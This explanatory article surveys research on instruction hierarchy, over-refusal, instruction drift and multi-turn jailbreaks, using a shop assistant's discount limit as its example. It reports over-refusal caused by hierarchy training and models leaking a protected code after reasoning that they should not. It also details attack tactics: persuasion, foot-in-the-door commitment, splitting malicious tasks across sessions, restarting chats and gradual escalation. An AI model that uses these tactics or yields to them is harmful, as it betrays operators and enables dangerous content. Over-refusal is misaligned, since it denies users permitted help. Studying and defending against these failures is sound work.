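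OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the gains carried over to tests that look quite different from the training tasks. In conversations people wrote to attack earlier OpenAI models, the model put the developer's instruction ahead of the user's 95% of the time, up from 83%. On the benchmark from Mu's group, GPT-5-Mini-R passed 89% of the handwritten tests and 95% of the distracting ones. It also became better at following a written safety policy in its system prompt. In a test of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

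One result didn't move at all. When the system message conflicted with the developer's, compliance stayed at 86%.

Extra wording helped less with a model trained this thoroughly. The researchers tried explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt and repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one. Repetition made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. On GPT-5-Mini-R, they tested safeguards that also included checks by a second model. The gains were small and came with larger losses in general ability, and some safeguards made the model both less robust and less capable. An operator who copies a defensive paragraph from an old guide may therefore be making the model less capable for protection it already has.

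Training on conflicting instructions can still leave gaps. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish an instruction's *goal*, or what to accomplish, from its *constraints*, which limit how. They found that neither IH-Challenge nor a similar NVIDIA dataset contained conflicts between two goals, so they generated 9,544. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The model should treat the user's instruction as text and wrap it in tags. If it obeys the user instead, it also reveals its system prompt.

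No real operator would write this prompt, but the training still helped with realistic conflicts. The researchers divided each model's score on conflicting tasks by its score on matching tasks without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, both small open models. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's dataset also worked better than using that part alone. The researchers ran no attacks that adapted to the newly trained models, so it is unclear how much of the gain would survive such attacks.

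### What strictness costs

Nobody could bypass the system prompt of an assistant that refused every request. Training doesn't go that far, but it can push a model toward *over-refusal*, where the model refuses things the rules allow. For example, if a shopper asks the kitchen assistant for 5% off an espresso machine, which the rule permits, a model that has learned to be suspicious of haggling might say no and lose the sale. Most of the shop's customers will never attack the assistant, so even a small rise in mistakes like this could cost the shop more than an occasional bypass.

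Wallace's group found that, as a side effect, the first hierarchy training made the model do worse than the baseline on two sets of harmless requests that looked like attacks. One set contained innocent questions about the system prompt, such as whether the assistant has a web browser, and the other contained permitted requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers had built both sets to provoke this failure and expected little effect in ordinary use.

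Guo and colleagues measured the trade more directly by training a version of the model without the tasks that punish needless refusals.

| Measure (higher is better) | All tasks | Without the anti-refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness when instructions conflict | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

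The version without those tasks would have looked better on robustness and safety alone. It scored 1.6 points higher on robustness but 16 points lower on helpfulness, a loss few operators would accept.

Even when it used all the tasks, the training made the model's ordinary replies somewhat worse. On questions typical of what people ask ChatGPT for economically useful work, GPT-5-Mini's replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-5-Mini-R. A separate score for how much users would like the style of a reply fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed. OpenAI put these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which is too favorable, because the paper acknowledges slight regressions in the win rate and the style score.

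Over-refusal probably doesn't fully explain those losses, since GPT-5-Mini-R did about as well as the original on one test of needless refusals and much better on another. But both tests are narrow. They check whether a model accepts a request that resembles an attack when a rule has been changed to allow it, and a model could pass them while becoming a little stiffer or less useful in ordinary conversation.

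Chen and colleagues found that, in a small fraction of cases, their trained models did better on a task when a conflicting instruction was present than when it was absent. The researchers had trained the models only on examples with conflicting instructions, and they concluded that future training should also include ordinary requests.

### What 88.2% means for someone who can try again

The most useful result for an operator comes from the human attacks in the IH-Challenge study. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, with education ranging from a high school diploma to a PhD. Each worker received several assignments, each to break one type of rule on one version of the model. They could read the replies and refine their messages. They received base pay, and those who broke a given type of rule on a given version also shared a bounty, usually $510.

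GPT-5-Mini withstood 63.8% of these assignments and GPT-5-Mini-R withstood 88.2%. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted about 99.6% of individual attempts, but workers made an average of 52 attempts per assignment, and at least one attempt worked in almost 12% of assignments.

On average, about one in nine people who set out to break the kitchen shop's rule with a similar effort would succeed, although the rate would depend on the rule. A log full of refusals could still make the shop's assistant look almost unbreakable, as in the Chevrolet case.

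The 88.2% also includes people who gave up. A worker who failed after 50 attempts might have succeeded on the 60th or might never have succeeded, and the score counts both cases the same way. The score also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. If the rule protects the supplier's price, the first successful attacker can post the price online, and the assistant's resistance to everyone else no longer matters. Bypassing a discount limit does less damage, because each bypass costs the shop one bad sale.

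The training still helped. Workers averaged 33 attempts per assignment against the original model. They made more against GPT-5-Mini-R but succeeded about a third as often. For a shop, that could mean more attackers give up before they find something that works. But OpenAI describes GPT-5-Mini-R as an internal model, so an operator shouldn't assume that the model it rents is equally robust.

### Why fixed tests flatter a model

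GPT-5-Mini averaged 84.1% on the 16 tests but only 63.8% against people who could adapt. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second test allowed dozens of attempts at each task. But a determined user also has dozens of attempts, which is a large part of the problem.

A fixed test uses existing messages, often written to defeat a different model. Training or a new clause in the system prompt can raise the score by stopping those messages, even if a slightly different message would still work. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker searches for that different message, using each refusal to decide what to change. The score on a fixed test is therefore closer to an upper limit on the model's resistance than to an estimate of it.

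A written reminder can work well on fixed tests but much less well against a user who keeps revising the message. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested a fixed reminder of the instruction hierarchy, placed after the user's message. On fixed conflicts about the form of an answer, the reminder sharply reduced failures in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. When an attacking model could revise its message up to eight times, the same reminder still helped Gemma, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude worse. A second check on the input or the draft reply also helped less under adaptive attack, reducing GPT-5.3's failures by 45%, compared with 86% on the fixed tests.

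Heavier training doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues froze GPT-5-Mini-R so it could no longer learn, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as it trained.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. It re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that consist only of careful wording. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers designed adaptive attacks for each defense, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

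The 90% figure doesn't measure a shopper's chance of getting 30% off an espresso machine. The defenses were mostly meant to stop harmful requests or hostile text in documents, and the researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defense could fail, regardless of the effort. The paid workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini-R are a better guide to what a shop might face because they had ordinary skills and a modest financial incentive, and the rules they tried to break resembled a shop's.

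## Why does a long conversation weaken a system prompt even without an attack?

Most tests of the instruction hierarchy put the system prompt and the conflicting message close together. In real use, a customer might talk to the kitchen shop's assistant for half an hour about grinders and boiler descaling before bringing up the price. By then, thousands of words separate the shop's rules from the customer's latest message. The software still sends the whole system prompt with every new message, but the model may follow it less reliably than it did at the start.

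This gradual loss is called *instruction drift*, and it happens even with customers who aren't trying to bypass anything. In models from 2023, it began within a few exchanges. Most of the newest models keep a single explicit rule much better, but they can still drift far from instructions about character and manner.

### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of how a system prompt weakens over a conversation, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, each calling for behavior that a short program could score from 0 to 1, such as replying in French or sounding joyful. They gave two copies of the same model different prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds, one as the user and the other as the assistant.

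The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and had the assistant answer again. To test the French instruction, they might ask in English what a tourist should do in London and check whether the answer was in French. The probes never became part of the conversation, so they couldn't reinforce the instruction in later rounds.

In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it had never seen. It could only have learned about that prompt from the other chatbot's messages, so an assistant talking to a joyful partner might start to sound joyful too. GPT-3.5 followed its system prompt more consistently, but its score for doing so still fell by 10%.

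Neither chatbot was trying to make the other break a rule, but the test was harder than ordinary customer service because the partner often had a strong style of its own. Some probes also encouraged a lapse, such as a request for the joyful assistant to describe its most disappointing experience.

### Does the model stop attending to the prompt?

An obvious explanation is that the system prompt has to compete with more and more text. Li and colleagues measured this by adding up the attention weights αₜ on the system prompt's tokens:

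π = Σ αₜ, over every token t in the system prompt

The attention weights across the whole context add up to 1, so π is the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly, π would equal the prompt's length divided by the length of the context. A 500-token prompt would get half the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a context of 10,000. The share would fall a little with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

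Li and colleagues found a different pattern when they tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, once the user had added a message.

One paper explains this weakening with a simplified transformer, treating each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The system prompt's tokens point in a fairly narrow range of directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the tokens that the model generates stay close to that range, so they don't widen it much. A user's words can point outside the range and widen it, so that the system prompt accounts for a smaller part of it. This shows how the weakening could arise, but the simplified transformer leaves out much of what a real one does.

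Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt falls as the model drifts from it, but they describe this as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. They then changed the attention directly, replacing the prompt's share, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaling down the weights on everything else to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt more consistently, though stronger settings also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Attention to the prompt therefore affects how well the model follows it, but extra attention might help even if something other than falling attention caused the drift.

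To isolate the prompt's influence more directly, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a small model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the numbers inside the network at each later position. Since the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is about 0.55 to 0.7 (unrelated to the attention weights). If α is 0.6, each tenfold increase in distance leaves about a quarter of the difference.

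Xiang then offset the dilution by adding attention to the prompt, and the decay stopped in networks that were early in training. This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are misleading, because a network can put a lot of weight on tokens that carry little information, and information from the prompt can reach later positions through the tokens in between. In conversations with several turns, extra attention to the instruction tended to improve adherence, but a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the conversation. If dilution were the whole explanation, the growing boost should probably have worked better.

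Holding the later text fixed also prevents the system prompt from shaping the assistant's replies, which in practice help maintain the prompt's effect. Xiang suggests that a feature like language persists mainly through the text the assistant has produced. An assistant that has answered ten questions in French has ten French replies in its context. The shop's 10% limit has no such support if the customer has only asked about descaling, because none of the earlier replies reflect it.

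### Missing the rule, misranking it, or breaking it anyway

Kariyappa and Suh, at NVIDIA, examined what goes wrong when a conflict arises late in a conversation. They took existing tests in which the user's last message contradicts the system prompt, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and that message, keeping the conflict the same. At each length, 541 tests concerned the form of the answer, such as its letter case or number of bullet points, and 1,860 concerned protected information or attempts to take over the assistant.

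The researchers could read the models' written reasoning, so they had another model sort each failure by the first step that went wrong. In the kitchen shop, the three types would look like this:

- **Missing the instruction:** the reasoning never mentions the 10% limit.
- **Ranking it wrongly:** the reasoning mentions the limit but concludes that the shopper's request takes priority.
- **Breaking it anyway:** the reasoning correctly concludes that 10% is the most the assistant can offer, and the reply offers 30%.

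Longer conversations generally produced more failures, especially in the tests about form, and changed the type of failure. With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from ranking the instructions wrongly. As more exchanges were inserted, it increasingly missed the system instruction. Google's Gemma-4-31B shifted in the same direction, though it failed much less often.

Results differed in the tests about protected information, where Gemma rarely failed at any conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed modestly more often as the conversation grew, usually by reasoning correctly and then breaking the rule. In one such failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and the user asked for a description of the instructions in another form. Claude noted in its reasoning that the reply must not include the code, then included it. Written reasoning is an incomplete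 record of what a network computes, so the categories can suggest the cause of a failure but can't prove it.

The steepest decline came in a separate test of Gemma. The system prompt was a paragraph of general guidance that included a rule to respond only in English, and the user eventually asked for the previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and 0% of the time after eight. But when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered with near-perfect accuracy at every conversation length. It was also nearly always right when asked whether its own reply had broken a rule.

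That test shows an extreme case of drift, since the same model had a low failure rate on the 541 varied rules about form. After eight exchanges, Gemma could still find the English-only rule and recognize that it applied, but it didn't use the rule when the task was simply to answer the customer, so losing access to the rule can't explain the failure.

### How well newer models keep an explicit rule

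Small models still quickly become less reliable at following explicit rules. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in 240 scripted conversations in which the user set formatting rules, changed or withdrew some of them, and sometimes asked about something else in between. On average, the model followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% of those in force at the eighth.

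The user, not an operator, set these rules, so the model didn't have to resolve a conflict between roles. Conversations also began with one or two rules and could later have three, so some of the decline may be because following several rules at once is harder.

Asking the model to write out the current rules before each answer lowered the share of rules it satisfied over the whole conversation from 79% to 59%, and its lists were almost always wrong. Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list accurate. It learned to do so for 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it obeyed rules that the user had withdrawn more than twice as often as before, so learning to track the rules did not teach it to act on them correctly. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies fixed that.

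Newer and larger models did much better in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026). The researchers gave seven models a single rule each, then continued the conversation with related questions that never repeated the rule. On average, the share of replies that satisfied both the rule and the latest request barely fell, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed. The clear exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro, which succeeded only 62.4% of the time overall.

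A follow-up tested six of the models, excluding Gemini. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and still 90.3% at turn 50. When the rule involved a number, the models could always state the rule at turn 50 but obeyed it only 79.2% of the time. All of those failures involved counting something within the reply, which is hard for a model at any point in a conversation.

In 70 of the 79 failures in the main test, the model could repeat the rule correctly when asked. The same thing happened with Gemma's English-only rule. An operator therefore can't check for drift by asking the assistant for its instructions, because an assistant that has stopped following the discount limit may still describe it correctly.

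The main test had only 25 conversations per model at each length, and the rules again came from the user. The users were also cooperative, so the test didn't cover people who deliberately use a long conversation to apply pressure. Still, these results make it hard to argue that every model steadily loses every rule as a conversation grows.

### Drifting back to the default

Instructions about character fade more than explicit rules do. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user's messages came from a fixed list. Earlier experiments used a second chatbot as the user, so the two models could influence each other. Every conversation was well within the amount of text the model could read at once.

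The models stayed in character less well on every measure as the conversations went on. They declined faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

As the characters faded, each model's answers became more like those it gave with no character assigned, not more erratic. This showed both in a personality test and in the wording of the answers. The researchers suggest that the accumulating conversation dilutes the character description until the model returns to the behavior it learned in training.

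That return to the default sometimes made the models safer. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character were more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without a character. As the conversation continued, they refused more of those questions and came closer to their normal behavior. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless questions.

Li and colleagues had warned of the opposite danger, that a model would be easier to jailbreak as it drifted away from the safety instructions in its system prompt. Both effects are possible because a refusal the model learned in training can return when the system prompt loses influence, but no training supports a restriction that exists only in the system prompt.

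This suggests that an operator's most vulnerable instructions are those that ask for something the model wouldn't do anyway. If the kitchen shop's system prompt lost all its influence, the assistant would still be friendly and refuse to help build a weapon, but it might offer more than 10% off or reveal the supplier's price. None of the persona studies tested a discount limit, so this is an inference from how characters fade over long conversations.

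This drift can also be hard to notice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is meant to teach by asking questions but gradually starts giving answers. Each answer may be correct and polite, and the student may prefer it, but the tutor is no longer teaching the way the operator designed it to.

A model's default character can also drift during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in three models' activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. They tracked the models' position along it through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The models stayed close to the default while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI.

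The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. The subject of the conversation therefore seems to matter more than its length alone. A shop assistant that mostly answers practical questions is safer than a companion app, whose users are likely to talk about the subjects that move a model away from its default.

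### Reminders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Li and colleagues reinserted the system prompt before the user's messages, hidden from the user. This worked particularly well late in the conversation but used up a lot of the context.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes coding agents that, late in a long session, stop running tests after each edit, though the system prompt still requires it. Repeating the whole prompt every few turns would waste tokens, so the software inserts a short reminder when the relevant situation comes up. In early experiments, the agents complied noticeably more often when the reminder arrived as a user message than as a system message. The instruction hierarchy would suggest the opposite, and the result may be another case of models giving more weight to the kind of message they most often answer.

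*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of reminders. The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so recent models can lose most of an assigned character in a fairly short conversation. Some of the fall may have occurred because the conversation moved on to subjects where symptoms were less likely to show.

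| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| A correction written for the behavior that had drifted | 87% |

Each reminder was present for only one reply, and its effect didn't last. When reminders repeated the full description on a fixed schedule, ratings held steady on average over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches that didn't. Reminding the model only after the ratings showed drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a schedule, perhaps because the drift had to become large before it triggered a reminder.

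The targeted correction did far better, but the model that wrote it was given the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success, which showed which behaviors to restore. An operator would find it harder to write such a correction for a vague instruction, such as to be warm and professional, than for a specific rule.

Reminders can also make a forbidden behavior more likely by mentioning it, at least in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. When Varshney and Yadav inserted an accurate list of the current rules at every turn, the untrained model satisfied 88% of them instead of 80%. But when the list also named the withdrawn rules and told the model not to follow them, it followed a withdrawn rule 38% of the time, up from 13%.

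### Asking the model to check itself

Gemma could detect a conflict that it had failed to act on, so another possible remedy is to ask about the conflict separately. Kariyappa and Suh built two checks that do this, both using the model that writes the replies.

The first check runs on the user's latest message while the model is writing its reply. If it finds a conflict with an earlier instruction, the software discards the reply, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and starts again. The second check runs on the finished draft and has the model revise it if it breaks any rules. Only the second check can catch a model that reasons correctly and then breaks the rule in its reply.

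| | Checking the message | Checking the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in median response time (Gemma) | 17% | 48% |
| Needless warnings, GPT-5.3 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Needless warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Reduction in successful adaptive attacks, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

The needless warnings come from tests about the form of an answer, on requests that were compatible with the system prompt. A warning doesn't necessarily spoil the reply, and on Gemma the checks lowered the success rate on compatible requests by at most about half a percentage point. But in the tests about protected information, Claude raised needless warnings on 20.8% of compatible requests when it checked its drafts.

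Checking the draft worked better against drift than checking the message. In the long conversations with fixed conflicts about form, checking the draft reduced failures by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. Checking the message worked better against an attacker who revised the message, but neither check reduced failures by nearly as much in that case.

The two checks failed for different reasons. The message check raised a warning in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model had usually identified the conflict and then broken the rule anyway. The draft check more often failed by approving a reply it should have rejected. With Claude, for example, it often accepted a refusal that quoted the phrase the system prompt was supposed to protect.

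## What does a user gain by pressing on after a refusal?

Most customers who learn that 10% is the kitchen shop's best offer will either accept it or leave. A user who keeps pressing has several advantages over the assistant, none of which requires technical skill. How much these advantages help depends heavily on the model. In tests published in 2026, persistent users got past some models most of the time, but got past the most resistant ones in only a few percent of conversations.

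### Why persistence helps

A user can learn something from every refusal. If a shopper asks for 30% off and the assistant explains that it can't discount any item by more than 10%, the shopper learns the exact limit and that it applies to discounts, so they might ask for a free grinder next. The assistant could refuse without giving a reason, but that would annoy honest customers, and the shopper would still learn that one approach doesn't work.

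*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from reading a model's replies. The study gave 13 models tools and written policies for jobs in areas such as finance and office work. Another model tried to get each one to do something the policies prohibited, such as sending customer records outside the company. These policies resemble an operator's rules more than the refusals that a maker trains into a model. In one version of the test, the attacker read each reply before writing its next message. In the other, it wrote its messages without seeing the replies. Every model failed more often when the attacker could read the replies, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 11% of conversations to 22%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1% to 4%. Some of the attacks also used documents or tool results, so the rates don't measure pressure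 from the user alone.

Earlier concessions stay in the context, and the model continues from them. Suppose the assistant exceeds its discount limit by agreeing to 12% off because a delivery arrived late. When the shopper then asks for 15%, going a little further is consistent with what the assistant has already done. The customer who talked a small British shop's chatbot into 80% off reportedly got one discount and then asked for more.

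A user can also split a goal into requests that each look harmless. A shopper could ask the kitchen assistant several questions about margins and work out the supplier's price from the answers. A check that reads one message at a time may miss this. Criminals use a similar method to get past trained refusals. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that Cisco's Talos security group read logs of attackers' prompts and found that safeguards failed when the attackers divided malicious work among several sessions. Safeguards also failed when attackers claimed ownership, presumably of the systems under attack.

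The user can also start a new conversation, which normally contains the system prompt but none of the earlier refusals. The assistant then has no reason to be suspicious, while the user remembers which approach nearly worked. Each new conversation also gives the user another chance to succeed by luck.

### Fifty-one replies to a user who won't stop

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied what happens when a user pursues the same goal for far longer than most tests allow. They chose three models whose weights anyone can download (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B). The two harmful requests were for specialized medical advice that should come from a professional and for dangerous information about building weapons. The study therefore tested trained refusals, without any operator's rules.

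A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable. This copy was told to keep pursuing the harmful goal, and the researchers used no coded text, role-play or other standard jailbreak methods. They measured conversation length by *depth*, which counts messages from both sides, starting with the opening request at 0. A conversation that ends at depth 11 therefore contains six replies from the model, and one that ends at depth 101 contains 51.

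In the short conversations, the model wrote two alternative replies at each of its turns, and the simulated user wrote two responses to each. By depth 11 this produced a tree with 2,048 complete paths, and the researchers grew ten trees for each combination of model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they couldn't extend the trees to depth 101 and instead ran 2,500 unbranched long conversations per combination. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

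| Share of replies labeled safe | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In four of the six cases, a test that stopped after one reply would have given the model a perfect score. The decline began around the second reply and was steepest early on. Gemma's rate on the medical request fell by 47 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 23 over the next 45, so a user gained most from the first few follow-ups.

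The table understates how often the user eventually succeeded. Each figure covers only the replies at a single point, and the researchers continued the conversations after the first unsafe reply, though a real attacker may need only one. At depth 101, 85% of Gemma's replies to the medical request were unsafe, so at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply.

### Milder messages, worse replies

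Llama Guard also labeled the simulated user's messages, which became milder over time. It labeled many of the early ones unsafe, but from about depth 30 or 40 it labeled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies continued to get worse even so.

Milder messages did not bring safer replies, as they should have if each reply depended only on the message just before it. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation's history matters. The early demands and the model's concessions are still in the context, and once the model has begun to help, its own replies may make further help more likely.

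They also acknowledge that a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal. Once the kitchen assistant has offered 30% off an espresso machine, a shopper can ask whether the same applies to the grinder. That question is polite and mentions no number, but it asks for another forbidden discount. A filter that judged only that message would probably let it through, whichever explanation accounts for more of the decline.

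The study is a proof of concept. It used two requests and three fairly small models, and one classifier made all the judgments. A person might disagree with that classifier about borderline medical advice or a reply that half refuses. The conversation's length, the repeated demands and the model's concessions increased together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Some weakening might have happened without any pressure, since models can drift from their instructions even in friendly conversations.

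The results don't give a failure rate for the kitchen shop either. An operator's rule has less training behind it than a refusal to help build weapons, so it might fail sooner. But many shops use larger and newer models than the ones tested.

### Ordinary persuasion

The simulated user in that study was persistent but not especially persuasive. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, have tested whether the persuasion tactics people use on each other also work on models. They tested seven principles from Cialdini's book *Influence*, including authority, praise and shared identity.

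Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, began with 28,000 conversations in which they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model had been trained to refuse both requests. Each persuasive message had a matched version without the persuasion. For instance, one version cited the assurance of a famous AI developer, and the other cited someone who knew nothing about AI. Persuasion raised the share of requests the model granted from 33% to 72%.

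That model is now old and was small even then, so Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues repeated the experiment on three reasoning models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) reports the results of 126,000 conversations, each asking how to make one of six regulated substances. Persuasion raised the success rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

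The researchers deliberately chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss. The starting rate of 35.3% is therefore not typical of how these models treat dangerous requests, and persuasion might be less effective on requests they almost always refuse.

The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from what psychologists call commitment, or the foot in the door. The user first made an easier, related request, which the model granted, and then made the real one. Appeals to shared identity raised the rate from 23% to 45%, while praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. The researchers caution against ranking the principles by these figures, because the effects depended a lot on the wording of each message.

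Commitment is the tactic closest to pressing on in a real conversation, and it supports the idea that earlier concessions matter. People who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger because they want to be consistent. The explanation for a model may be simpler. Its context now contains a detailed answer of the same kind for it to continue from. The researchers' published example doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the comparison conversation opened with the real request.

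Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues think it is most likely because models learn from a huge amount of human writing in which people defer to experts and do favors for friends, and because later training rewards replies people find cooperative. Persuasion still worked on models that reasoned, though they sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. The increase was less than half as large as in 2025, but the earlier experiment also included an easier request, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

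All of this concerned trained refusals. Still, a shopper who mentions being a loyal customer, or says that other shops give everyone 20%, is using the same tactics on the discount limit, though most shoppers wouldn't think of it as an attack.

### Commercial models under repeated pressure

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with longer attacks on 15 commercial models. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks, and the longer tests comprised 1,456 conversations across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are the attack success rates for six of the models:

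| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the first column, but when attackers could continue, they succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. The second column gives the success rate per attack, and conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher.

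Amazon's model and its two sister models appear to become safer when the attacker has more turns. Persistence alone can't cause that, since an attacker with several turns could always send the single message and stop. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how directly the attacks began. That difference probably affected the other models too, so subtracting the first column from the second doesn't accurately measure what persistence adds.

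Success depended much more on the model than on the tactic. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but for any one tactic, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart.

Conley and Chang tested the models without an operator's system prompt or extra filters, but finished products can fail in the same way. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. The 88% success rate in the article's headline matches Grok's overall rate in the table and doesn't appear to be a rate for questions about biological weapons.

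The best evidence for rules like an operator's again comes from Asif and colleagues, who ran the same attacks for different numbers of turns. GPT-4o took a prohibited action in 5% of conversations when the attacker had one turn, 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% over the full length. The rate rose from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 0% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

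### When persistence gains little

Those last two models are evidence that a long argument doesn't have to end in failure, and *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) provides more. It tested 60 models in nine uncomfortable situations. In one, the user wanted a doctor's note for a sick day they hadn't taken. In another, the user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54. Every model got the same four messages from the user, each more insistent than the last. Newer and more capable models gave in less often, and the correlation between a model's capability score and how often it gave in was between −0.64 and −0.69.

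When models wrote the false doctor's note, they did so in their first reply 94% of the time, compared with 79% for fake customer reviews. A user who met a refusal in these situations seldom gained anything from the three remaining messages. *ADVERSA* (2026), a much smaller test of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, had a similar result. The attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second.

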